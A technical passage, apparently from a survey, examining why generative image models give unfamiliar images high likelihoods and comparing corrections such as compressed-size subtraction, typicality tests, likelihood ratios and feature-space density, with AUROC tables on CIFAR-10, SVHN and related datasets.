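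If both sources are equally probable beforehand, the last term is zero. The first term on the right equals $-\log_2 p(x) - |C(x)|$, which is $D$ times $S(x)$. The score is therefore a log-likelihood ratio per pixel value.

Assuming equal prior probabilities matters little for images of this size. If only one image in a million were unfamiliar, the last term would be about −20 bits. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is less than 0.01 bits per dimension in magnitude, much smaller than ordinary differences in $S$.

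The trained model saves $-S$ bits per pixel value compared with the compressor. Serrà and colleagues expected this saving to be large for familiar images. They expected the compressor to produce very small files for simple unfamiliar images and, for complex ones, to do badly but still better than a model trained on other images. If so, $S$ would be positive for unfamiliar images and negative for familiar ones, which would make zero a natural threshold.

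The following numbers, in bits per dimension, are invented to show how the correction works. Suppose a model trained on photographs scores a detailed photograph and a smooth picture of a house number.

| Invented example | Negative log-likelihood | Compressed size | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed photograph (familiar) | 3.5 | 5.0 | −1.5 |
| Smooth house number (unfamiliar) | 2.4 | 3.2 | −0.8 |

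Likelihood alone would flag the photograph first, because its 3.5 is higher than the house number's 2.4. The corrected score flags the house number first, because the model saves only 0.8 bits on it, compared with 1.5 on the photograph.

A threshold of zero would accept both images. This could easily happen in practice, because a model that predicts pixels well from their neighbours may compress images better than PNG even when they are unlike its training data. Serrà and colleagues also suggest taking a threshold from the scores of the training images. In their experiments they report AUROC, which needs no threshold.

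### The published gains

The best-known results use FLIF and models trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROCs for negative log-likelihood and for $S$.

| OOD dataset | Glow, likelihood | Glow, $S$ | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
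| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The improvement is largest on the simple datasets that likelihood had ranked the wrong way round. Traffic signs and faces also improve considerably. The two datasets of varied photographs, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, are harder. PixelCNN++ gains almost nothing on CIFAR-100 and gets worse on TinyImageNet. Both share some kinds of animals and vehicles with CIFAR-10, so even a perfect detector of unknown objects would miss some of their images.

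The last row should be 0.5, because CIFAR-10's test images come from the same source as its training images and a detector should not flag them more often. But by Glow's corrected score, the test image is less familiar in 62% of random pairs.

### Training images on the in-distribution side

Schirrmeister and colleagues point out that Serrà and colleagues used training images as the in-distribution data. A model usually assigns a slightly higher likelihood to images it was trained on than to new ones. The compressor was not trained on either, so subtracting file size does not offset this advantage.

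The correction makes the advantage more visible, raising the AUROC for new CIFAR-10 images from 0.564 to 0.618. Likelihoods vary greatly between plain and cluttered images, which hides a small difference between training and test images. Subtracting file size probably removes much of this variation without removing the difference.

Part of Glow's 0.736 on CIFAR-100 must therefore come from Glow scoring its own training images more favorably than new ones, so 0.618 is a fairer baseline than 0.5. A threshold set from the training scores would also be too strict, and would probably flag more new images from the training distribution than intended.

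On SVHN, training images seem to matter less than the choice of compressor. Schirrmeister and colleagues repeated the correction with PNG, and Bomatter and colleagues did so with their flow-matching model and test images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Resultant*, tried it with a variational autoencoder. All the AUROCs below are for CIFAR-10 against SVHN with PNG:

| Model and source | Likelihood | Corrected with PNG |
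|---|---|---|
| Glow, Serrà and colleagues | 0.083 | 0.787 |
| PixelCNN++, Serrà and colleagues | 0.083 | 0.787 |
| Glow, Schirrmeister and colleagues | 0.088 | 0.754 |
| PixelCNN++, Schirrmeister and colleagues | 0.126 | 0.823 |
| Variational autoencoder, Li and colleagues | 0.249 | 0.757 |
| Flow-matching model, Bomatter and colleagues | 0.105 | 0.782 |

The later results are close to the 0.787 that Serrà and colleagues got with PNG, so most of the drop from 0.950 comes from replacing FLIF with PNG. On CIFAR-100, the training images may have mattered more. Serrà and colleagues report 0.683 with Glow and PNG, whereas Schirrmeister and colleagues got 0.573.

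### The choice of compressor

Serrà and colleagues report no large difference between compressors except in a few isolated cases, but some of those cases are important. When a Glow model trained on Fashion-MNIST is tested against MNIST, the corrected AUROC is 0.493 (about chance) with JPEG2000, 0.841 with PNG and 0.997 (almost perfect) with FLIF.

The best compressor depends on the OOD dataset. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, JPEG2000 gives a higher AUROC than FLIF on SVHN (0.974) and TinyImageNet (0.875 against 0.716), but a lower one on CelebA (0.701 against 0.863). The paper says the score has no settings to tune apart from the choice of model and compressor. That choice can matter a great deal, and making it by comparing AUROCs requires some OOD images.

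A mix-up between compressors also seems to explain an apparent benefit of larger models. The paper lists AUROCs of 0.765, 0.783 and 0.950 on SVHN for three increasing sizes of Glow, all supposedly with PNG. But 0.950 is the largest model's result with FLIF. Its PNG result, given elsewhere in the paper, is 0.787. The largest model's other entries also match its FLIF results. With PNG throughout, the largest model scores almost the same as the middle one on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and CelebA.

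### Pairs that the correction makes worse

Most of the published gains came from OOD images that were simpler than the training data. Bomatter and colleagues also trained on SVHN and CelebA, and Heng and colleagues applied the correction to diffusion models trained on each of the three datasets. The AUROCs are:

| In-distribution | OOD | Flow matching, likelihood | Flow matching, corrected | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, corrected |
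|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.091 | 0.921 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.990 | 0.080 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.574 | 0.516 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.814 | 0.485 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.999 | 0.028 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.105 | 0.972 |

With SVHN as the familiar dataset, the correction makes a nearly perfect detector worse in every case. Schirrmeister and colleagues saw the same with Glow, whose AUROC on SVHN against CIFAR-10 fell from 0.983 to 0.744. Averaged over their nine pairs, the correction still raised Glow's AUROC from 0.613 to 0.730. Someone who didn't know what unfamiliar images to expect might reasonably prefer the corrected score, but would give up some very good results.

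Li and colleagues explain why the correction helps in one direction and hurts in the other. They compare the average score of unfamiliar images with that of familiar ones. Write $N(x)$ for the negative log-likelihood in bits per dimension, so that $S = N - L$. The gap between the averages is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[S] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[S] = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[N] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[N]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[L] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[L]\big).$$

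The first bracket is the gap without the correction. The second is positive if the familiar images have larger files than the unfamiliar ones, and negative if they have smaller files. CIFAR-10 images have larger files than SVHN images, so the correction adds to the gap when CIFAR-10 is the familiar dataset and subtracts the same amount when the two swap roles.

Subtracting the compressed size can reverse a correct ranking. In the invented example, suppose a second model, trained on house numbers, encodes the house number in 2.1 bits per dimension and the photograph in 3.8. Likelihood alone correctly ranks the photograph as less familiar. The compressed sizes are still 3.2 and 5.0, so $S$ is −1.1 for the house number and −1.2 for the photograph. The detector would flag the familiar house number first, because the difference in compressed size (1.8) is slightly larger than the difference in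 likelihood (1.7).

The correction does less harm when the model encodes complex unfamiliar images badly enough. For the variational autoencoder of Li and colleagues, the PNG correction lowered the AUROC on SVHN against CIFAR-10 only from 0.999 to 0.993. Serrà and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.998 and 1.000 for PixelCNN++ trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on CIFAR-10. A model trained on grey images of clothing probably encodes colour photographs so poorly that their larger file sizes do not offset the poor encoding.

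### When the averages mislead

The formula does not explain the flow-matching result on CelebA against SVHN. SVHN images generally have smaller files than faces, so the correction should have raised the AUROC. Instead, it fell from 0.179 to 0.077, so in about 92% of random pairs of a face and a house number, the model saved more bits over PNG on the house number.

One possible explanation is that AUROC depends on the spread of the scores as well as the gap between their averages. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.179 corresponds to a gap of 1.3 standard deviations in the wrong direction, and 0.077 to a gap of 2.0. Subtracting file size could have halved the gap and still lowered the AUROC from 0.179 to 0.077 if it also reduced the spread to a third of its original size. Such a large drop in spread is plausible because file size and likelihood are strongly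 correlated.

For Heng and colleagues' diffusion model, the correction raised the AUROC on the same pair from 0.105 to 0.972. The corrected AUROCs in the two directions add up to 1.001 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 1.001 for CIFAR-10 and CelebA, and 1.000 for SVHN and CelebA, as they would if the score did not depend on the training data. For the uncorrected likelihoods, the sums are between 1.08 and 1.39. The correction seems to have worked by removing nearly all the influence of the training data.

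Flagging small PNG files would produce almost the same results as the corrected diffusion scores. With the file sizes of Serrà and colleagues, it gives 0.923 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.517 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, compared with 0.921 and 0.519 for the corrected diffusion scores. The results differ more on CelebA (0.586 and 0.516), possibly because of differences in resizing.

Compressed size appears to have outweighed the likelihood in this experiment. The code may have combined the two quantities on different scales, or the diffusion likelihoods may have varied much less than the file sizes. The drop from 0.990 to 0.080 is therefore weak evidence against a correctly scaled subtraction. The 0.729 of Bomatter and colleagues and the 0.744 of Schirrmeister and colleagues are probably better guides to how much the subtraction usually hurts on SVHN against CIFAR-10.

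### Penalising images on both sides

Li and colleagues wanted a correction that would help whichever dataset was simpler, so theirs penalises images that are either simpler or more complex than the training data.

They measure complexity with a singular value decomposition, which rewrites an image as a sum of simple patterns, strongest first. Let $n(x)$ be the number of patterns needed to rebuild the image to a fixed accuracy, and $n_0$ a reference number chosen from the training data. The correction is then based on

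$$C(x) = \begin{cases} n(x)/n_0 & \text{if } n(x) < n_0,\\[2pt] 2 - n(x)/n_0 & \text{if } n(x) \geq n_0.\end{cases}$$

If the reference is 20 patterns, an image that needs 20 gets a value of 1, and images that need 10 or 30 get 0.5. The detector multiplies this value by a constant and adds the result to the log-likelihood as a bonus for familiarity. The constant is large enough that the average bonus on training images roughly cancels their average negative log-likelihood.

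The table compares this correction with the PNG version on the same kind of variational autoencoder. The last column adds a second change, which replaces the model's standard Gaussian prior over its latent variables with a distribution fitted to the training images.

| In-distribution | OOD | Likelihood | PNG correction | Two-sided correction | Two-sided, with fitted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
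| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.249 | 0.757 | 0.878 | 0.945 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.572 | 0.507 | 0.690 | 0.712 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.278 | 0.759 | 0.733 | 0.756 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.235 | 0.990 | 0.341 | 0.992 |

The two-sided correction matches or improves on likelihood for every pair here, but it still scores well below chance on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, which the PNG correction handles almost perfectly. The combined method has no such failure, but much of its 0.992 on that pair comes from the fitted distribution, which scored 0.897 without any complexity correction.

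The penalty does not guarantee familiar images a higher average bonus than unfamiliar ones, although Li and colleagues argue that it does. Suppose half the familiar images need 10 patterns and half need 30, while every unfamiliar image needs 20. The familiar images then get an average bonus of 0.5 and the unfamiliar ones get 1. A dataset as varied as CIFAR-10, which contains both plain backgrounds and cluttered scenes, could come close to this situation.

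The penalty also treats complexity itself as evidence. It resembles the smoothness score from *CSI*, which alone reached 0.859 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The two-sided correction gets 0.878 on that pair, so most of its success there may come from the complexity term. That term would do little to help detect an unknown object with ordinary texture, and it would make an image of a familiar bird in an empty sky more likely to be flagged as out-of-distribution.

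### How much complexity remains in the corrected score

Lu and colleagues tested the correction within a single dataset, CIFAR-10. Following the idea of Serrà and colleagues, they combined Glow's likelihood with JPEG file size and ranked the test images by the result. This ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with a ranking by JPEG size, smallest first. It also correlated with the uncorrected likelihoods of PixelCNN++ (0.98), the diffusion model (0.86) and iGPT (0.77). They conclude that the correction can change which images a detector flags without removing the underlying preference for simple images.

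The 0.96 is surprisingly high for a score meant to correct for complexity, since uncorrected PixelCNN++ had a correlation of only 0.90 with the same JPEG ranking. Lu and colleagues give no formula for their corrected score, and they define "JPEG complexity" as the negative of file size, so larger values mean simpler images. The method of Serrà and colleagues adds file size to the log-likelihood. Adding Lu and colleagues' JPEG complexity instead would strengthen the preference for simple images, which would easily explain the 0.96. If they did use the right sign, JPEG sizes may have varied too little to offset the likelihood.

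The result therefore does not settle whether the original correction leaves the bias in place, but there are other reasons to doubt that it removes it. The method subtracts one bit for every bit of compressed size, but a model's negative log-likelihood need not rise at that rate. If it rises by 0.6 bits for each extra bit of file size, the method overcorrects and simple images look unfamiliar, while if it rises by 1.2 bits, some of the original preference for simple images remains. The rate probably depends on the model, the compressor and how the images were resized. The losses on SVHN against CIFAR-10 look like overcorrection.

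Estimating the rate from the training images and subtracting accordingly would remove the linear relationship within that dataset. The detector would then depend on whatever other information the likelihood contains. CIFAR-100 gives some idea of how much there is, because file size alone cannot separate it from CIFAR-10. In the PNG tests by Schirrmeister and colleagues, the corrected AUROC on that pair was 0.573 with Glow and 0.571 with PixelCNN++.

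## Likelihood ratios, typicality tests and the limits of density

Subtracting an image's file size from its negative log-likelihood compares two probability models, the trained one and the compressor. Other remedies replace the compressor with a second neural network, flag very high likelihoods as well as low ones, or compute the likelihood from something other than pixels. Several of them raise the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from about 0.1 to above 0.9, but most of those tested on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 help much less there.

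Researchers disagree about whether the problem lies in the model or in the use of density as a score. If a model that had learned the training distribution perfectly would give house numbers a low density, better training might be enough. Otherwise, density is the wrong score however good the model is.

### Where a Gaussian's samples lie

In high dimensions, almost all samples from a distribution can lie far from its point of highest density. If an image $x$ consists of $D$ independent standard normal values, its log-density is $-\|x\|^2/2$ plus a constant, where $\|x\|$ is its distance from the origin. The density is therefore highest at the origin. But each squared value averages 1, so the squared distance averages $D$ and the distance is close to $\sqrt{D}$. For $D = 3{,}072$, the distance is about 55.4, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, so practically every sample lies between 52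 and 59 from the origin.

The reason is the difference in volume. A thin shell at distance $\sqrt{D}/2$ has a density about $10^{500}$ times higher than an equally thin shell at distance $\sqrt{D}$, but its volume is about $10^{924}$ times smaller, so a sample is about $10^{424}$ times less likely to fall there.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that image models behave in the same way. Their Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST gave a plain black image the highest density of anything they tested, yet they never saw it generate one. Samples come from the typical set, the region where the log-density is close to its average. If the entropy $H$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the model's own samples, the typical set contains the images for which

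$$\left|-\log p(x) - H\right| \leq \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. For the Gaussian, the left side equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\left|\,\|x\|^2 - D\,\right|$, which is zero exactly at distance $\sqrt{D}$. House numbers could have a higher density than photographs and still lie outside the typical set.

### A threshold on both sides

The typicality test uses the left side of that inequality as the OOD score, so it flags images whose likelihood is too low or too high. Nalisnick and colleagues estimate $H$ by averaging over the training images, which worked much better than sampling from the model.

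In the Glow experiment in "Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?", the model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.386 bits per dimension on its training images. The average for new CIFAR-10 images differed from that by 0.08, while SVHN images averaged 1.00 lower and a flat grey image was 2.80 lower. A two-sided threshold could therefore flag the SVHN images and the grey image, both of which Bishop's one-sided threshold accepts.

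Negative log-likelihood varies far more between single images than between batch averages, so the published test scores a batch of images from the same source. It compares their average negative log-likelihood with $H$. Nalisnick and colleagues set the threshold so that only 1% of the many batches they drew from held-out familiar images exceeded it. The table gives the share of batches that the test flagged when it used Glow.

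| Trained on | Tested on | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New CIFAR-10 images | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

A score of 100% on batches of ten is weak evidence of how well a detector judges images one at a time, because averaging makes even a slight difference between datasets visible. Bomatter and colleagues tested single images with a flow-matching model and got an AUROC of 0.790 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The test rated ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds as the least familiar.

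Against CIFAR-100, the test flagged only about 20% of batches even with 150 images in each. A simple explanation is that the two datasets' likelihoods are distributed almost identically, so no threshold on likelihood can separate them. Nalisnick and colleagues write that the result is unsurprising because CIFAR-10 is a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two datasets have no classes in common. Likelihood also failed to separate the datasets with a Glow trained on CelebA, where the average likelihood of the CIFAR images was closer than that of new faces to the average for the training faces.

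The typicality test's success also depends on the model. With models trained on Fashion-MNIST, the test flagged just 1% of 25-image batches from NotMNIST, a dataset of letters, when it used a PixelCNN, but 99% of two-image batches when it used a variational autoencoder.

Unfamiliar inputs can even fall inside the typical set. In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) point out that a flow cannot split a single Gaussian into separate clusters, so if the data form clusters, the model leaves a region of fairly high density between them. They trained a small flow on two clusters of points in a plane. The training points had an average log-likelihood of −3.25, and points midway between the clusters were only slightly lower, at −4.87. When the flow's starting distribution was a pair of Gaussians, the midway points fell to −40.11.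 This can't fully explain the results on images, because models trained only on trousers or only on sneakers still gave MNIST digits unexpectedly high likelihoods.

### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a more basic objection, which also applies to the typicality test. A density depends on the units and coordinates in which someone records the data. Stretching a region spreads its points out and lowers the density there, and squeezing raises it. In one dimension, replacing $x$ by $z = f(x)$, where $f$ is invertible, gives

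$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

Suppose $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and has density $2x$, so values near 1 are common and values near 0 are rare. Take two observations, A at $x = 0.2$ and B at $x = 0.8$, and record them in three ways:

| Recorded value | Density formula | Density at A | Density at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $2x$ | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| $x^2$ | $2x / 2x = 1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $x^3$ | $2x / 3x^2 = 2/(3x)$ | 3.33 | 0.83 |

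The observations are the same in every row, and each record can be converted into another without losing information. Yet B has a higher density than A in the first row and a lower one in the last. A detector that flags the least dense 5% of observations would flag those with $x$ below 0.224 in the first row, including A, and those with $x$ above 0.975 in the last. In the middle row, every observation has exactly the average log-density, so neither this detector nor the typicality test can distinguish between them.

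Le Lan and Dinh prove that, in any number of dimensions, a change of coordinates can make a perfect model's densities follow practically any ranking of the images. Changing a single coordinate is enough. Requiring the data to keep a particular distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, doesn't prevent this. In two or more dimensions, rotating a small region can swap a familiar point with an unfamiliar one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

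Less contrived, everyday transformations matter too. Image files usually store brightness after a power-law adjustment, roughly $x^{1/2.2}$. If one image is half as bright as another at every pixel, switching from raw to adjusted brightness lowers the darker image's log-density by 0.55 bits per dimension more than the brighter one's. For a CIFAR-sized image this comes to almost 1,700 bits, half the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 under Glow. A density ranking in pixel space therefore needs some further justification, though this doesn't mean that the choice of coordinates caused the SVHN reversal.

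One objection is that stored pixel values are whole numbers, so they have probabilities, which don't change when the values are relabeled. Le Lan and Dinh concede that their proof does not carry over directly to this case, but argue that the choice of how to divide the data into discrete values has a similar effect.

The ratio of two densities does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. Bishop's rule is itself such a ratio, with a uniform density over pixel space as the implicit second model. Ratio methods make the choice of second model explicit, but they still require a guess about what unfamiliar images look like.

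### Estimation error and thin regions

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee better than chance performance without assumptions about the unfamiliar data. *GradPCA* (2025), which proposes a detector for classifiers, includes a short version of the argument. Any detector accepts some images and flags others, so an opponent could choose all the unfamiliar images from the region it accepts. A detector that flags 5% of familiar images would then flag none of the unfamiliar ones.

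Bergamin and colleagues combine the typicality test with a score test because each can miss outliers that the other detects. The score test measures how strongly new data would push the model's parameters away from their trained values. Suppose the model is a standard Gaussian in $D$ dimensions with an adjustable mean. Ten copies of one image at distance $\sqrt{D}$ from the mean pass the typicality test, but their score statistic is ten times its expected value. An image at the mean has a score statistic of zero and is flagged only by the typicality test.

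Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, however, attribute the reversal to estimation error in the models. They assume that familiar and unfamiliar images do not overlap, so the true density of CIFAR-10's distribution at an image of a house number is zero, and any model that assigns a high density there is wrong. Under that assumption the coordinate argument fails, because zero divided by any stretching factor is still zero.

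Le Lan and Dinh correctly reply that the slightest Gaussian noise makes the density positive everywhere, but a positive density can be extremely small. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level and a house number differs from the nearest possible photograph by 20 levels at every pixel value. The log density at the house number would then be nearly 290 bits per dimension below the peak around that photograph. SVHN's actual advantage under Glow was 1.1 bits per dimension. A perfect model in pixel coordinates would therefore detect house numbers easily, provided that the distribution behind CIFAR-10 really contains nothing like them.

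The estimation account predicts that the reversal should shrink as models improve, but it is about as strong in diffusion and flow-matching models as in Glow. The account could still be right, because ordinary training barely penalises a model for assigning a little probability to house numbers, but the persistent reversal suggests that the errors are systematic. Five flow-matching models trained by Bomatter and colleagues disagreed about as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones, and a score that penalises disagreement reached only 0.332 on SVHN. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) start from the typical set instead and argue that a likelihood test can fail even when the model fits well.

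Kamkari and colleagues take a position between these in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. They place simple images in a region of high density but little volume. Suppose a model spreads ordinary images evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, where the density is about 1. Next to the cube is a slab with the same dimensions, except that it is only 0.001 thick in ten directions, so its volume is $10^{-30}$. If the model puts one millionth of its probability in the slab, the density there is $10^{24}$, but only one sample in a million comes from it.

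Kamkari and colleagues predict that unfamiliar images with surprisingly high likelihoods will have a low local intrinsic dimension, meaning that the model's distribution around them extends in few directions. Their detector sets one threshold for likelihood and another for local dimension, and flags images with either low likelihood or high likelihood but low local dimension. They report that it clearly outperforms likelihood alone. For a flow, estimating the dimension requires the full matrix of derivatives. According to Bomatter and colleagues, this is feasible for Glow but takes too much computation for flow-matching models.

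The thin-region and estimation accounts are compatible, since a tiny error in the probability of a thin region can become an enormous error in its density. They differ more on near pairs such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A perfect model might separate these two by density, but the two-threshold detector can't if both their likelihoods and their dimensions match.

### A background model trained on noisy images

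The best-known ratio method comes from Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They train a second model, the background model, on damaged copies of the training images. To make these copies, they replace each pixel value, with probability $\mu$, by a random number from 0 to 255. This should destroy objects but leave general background statistics mostly intact.

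As Salehi and colleagues explain, the method treats an image as a background part $x_B$ and a foreground part $x_F$ that are independent of each other. With $p$ for the main model and $p_0$ for the background model, the log-ratio is

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} = \big[\log p(x_B) - \log p_0(x_B)\big] + \big[\log p(x_F) - \log p_0(x_F)\big].$$

If both models describe the background equally well, the first bracketed term is zero and the ratio depends only on the foreground. A low ratio marks an image as unfamiliar.

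The effect of smoothness can cancel in the likelihood ratio, as an example with one pixel shows. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.1 and the main model gives the correct pixel value a probability of 0.9. An ideal background model would give it $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1/256 \approx 0.81$, so the pixel adds about 0.15 bits to the log-ratio. If the pixel is hard to predict and the main model gives the correct value a probability of 0.1, the background model gives it about 0.09, and the pixel again adds about 0.15 bits. Easy and hard pixels therefore contribute almost equally, but only if the noise leaves enough intact neighbours for the background model to predict pixels nearly as well as the main model.

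Serrà and colleagues criticise the likelihood-ratio method for requiring both models to capture the background equally well. The method reached an AUROC of 0.931 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the only pair of colour datasets on which Ren and colleagues tried it. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) reports that no single way of corrupting the images worked on all the datasets it tested. Choosing the best one also requires some out-of-distribution images, or a good guess about them.

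### A model of photographs in general

Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced the damaged images with a large, varied set of real ones, 80 Million Tiny Images. They trained a Glow model on this set, then fine-tuned a copy of it on CIFAR-10. The score is the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods. Models trained on different photographs rank images by likelihood almost identically, so the subtraction removes most of what they have in common, and the detector uses the small difference that remains.

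Schirrmeister and colleagues also tried a score that needs no second model. Their Glow processes an image at three scales. After each of the first two, some of the values leave the network and the rest continue at a coarser resolution, ending in a 4-by-4 grid. The log-likelihood is the sum of contributions from the three scales, and the last-scale score uses only the third. Across models trained on different datasets, the full likelihoods had an average rank correlation of 0.99, but the last-scale contributions had one of only 0.26. When the researchers swapped the last-scale values of a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number, the visible objects switched images too.

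The AUROCs are for Glow, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data:

| OOD dataset | Likelihood | Ratio to Tiny Images | Last scale only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.088 | 0.939 | 0.929 |
| LSUN | 0.693 | 0.892 | 0.828 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.668 | 0.600 |

Both scores almost completely correct the SVHN result, but they improve the CIFAR-100 result only slightly. When the roles are reversed, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, the ratio raises the AUROC only from 0.492 to 0.528. Unlike the PNG correction, the ratio does not worsen results where likelihood already worked. With SVHN as the familiar dataset and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, it raises the AUROC from 0.983 to 1.000.

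The two models in a likelihood ratio must make the same kinds of errors. When Schirrmeister and colleagues compared a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 with a PixelCNN++ trained on Tiny Images, the AUROC on SVHN house numbers was 0.166. PixelCNN++ encodes CIFAR photographs much better than Glow does, but its advantage on house numbers is smaller, so the CIFAR photographs had lower ratios than the house numbers.

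The likelihood ratio's performance also depends on the images used to train the background model. In a test on brain scans, one type of MRI image was familiar and three others were not. Likelihood alone scored 0.533, the ratio to a model of Tiny Images scored 0.683, and the ratio to a model of all four scan types scored 0.783. However, the background model behind the highest score had trained on the same three scan types the detector was supposed to flag.

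Other ratios have failed where plain likelihood succeeds. Kim and Yoon tested a likelihood ratio with ResFlow, a flow built without coupling layers. The ratio scored 0.851 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but with MNIST as the in-distribution dataset and Fashion-MNIST as the out-of-distribution one, it scored 0.087, compared with 0.979 for plain likelihood.

### Likelihood computed on features

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, compute the likelihood of an image's features instead of the image itself. The features are a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers that a trained network, the encoder, produces from the image. A diffusion model learns the distribution of the features of familiar images, and a low likelihood under this model marks an image as unfamiliar.

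A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels showed the usual reversal on SVHN. When Ding and colleagues trained it instead on features from a CIFAR-10 classifier, the house numbers received lower likelihoods than the photographs. They ran their main tests with ImageNet as the familiar dataset and four unfamiliar ones, including iNaturalist, which has photographs of plants and animals, and ImageNet-O, which they count as near. The AUROCs depend heavily on the encoder:

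| Encoder | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, trained with class labels | 0.991 | 0.914 | 0.952 |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 0.993 | 0.860 | 0.932 |
| DINO, trained without labels | 0.867 | 0.798 | 0.872 |
| MAE, trained to fill in hidden parts of images | 0.414 | 0.664 | 0.638 |

With MAE's features, likelihood tends to be higher for iNaturalist images than for in-distribution images. MAE learns by reconstructing pixels, so its features probably keep more low-level detail than those of the other encoders. The result is consistent with Le Lan and Dinh's warning that no representation is automatically suitable for density. Unlike the invertible transformations they consider, however, an encoder also discards information.

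The density model seems to matter less. With DINOv2's features, measuring the distance to nearby training images gives an average of 0.931, almost the same as the diffusion model's 0.932. Still, when Ding and colleagues trained diffusion models with many different settings on these features, the models with better likelihoods, meaning they encoded familiar features in fewer bits, detected unfamiliar images more accurately. On pixels, a worse likelihood can go with better detection, as the fully connected Glow showed.

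### Testing whether the noise looks like noise

The detector that Bomatter and colleagues call SITN, for "signal in the noise", uses a flow-matching model but never computes a likelihood. If the model were perfect, running it backwards would turn each familiar image into noise that looks like 3,072 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. SITN tests a single image as follows:

1. Run the flow backwards to turn the image into a list of noise values $Z$.
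2. Sort the values and compare them with the normal distribution, using the Anderson–Darling statistic. It is large if the values have the wrong mean, spread or shape.
3. Compute the power spectrum of $Z$, which gives the strength of each wave in it, and divide the standard deviation of these strengths by their mean. Independent noise gives a value close to 1, and repeating patterns give a higher one.
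4. Convert both statistics into quantiles among held-out familiar images, and use the larger quantile as the OOD score.

An image that is more extreme than 40% of familiar images on the first statistic and 98% on the second therefore scores 0.98. The threshold must be set using the combined scores of familiar images. If the two statistics were independent, a threshold of 0.95 would flag almost 10% of familiar images, because either statistic can exceed it.

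These tests can detect anomalies that distance from the centre misses. Suppose half the noise values are 1 and half are −1. The distance is exactly $\sqrt{D}$, so the noise looks typical, but the first statistic would reject it. Sorting normal draws in increasing order leaves their distance and distribution unchanged, but the smooth trend makes their power spectrum very uneven.

The next table compares SITN with likelihood, the single-image typicality test and DoSE, which Morningstar and colleagues proposed. DoSE measures how unusual an image is in its likelihood and in the Gaussian and volume terms that make up the likelihood. All four scores use the same flow-matching models.

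| In-distribution | OOD | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
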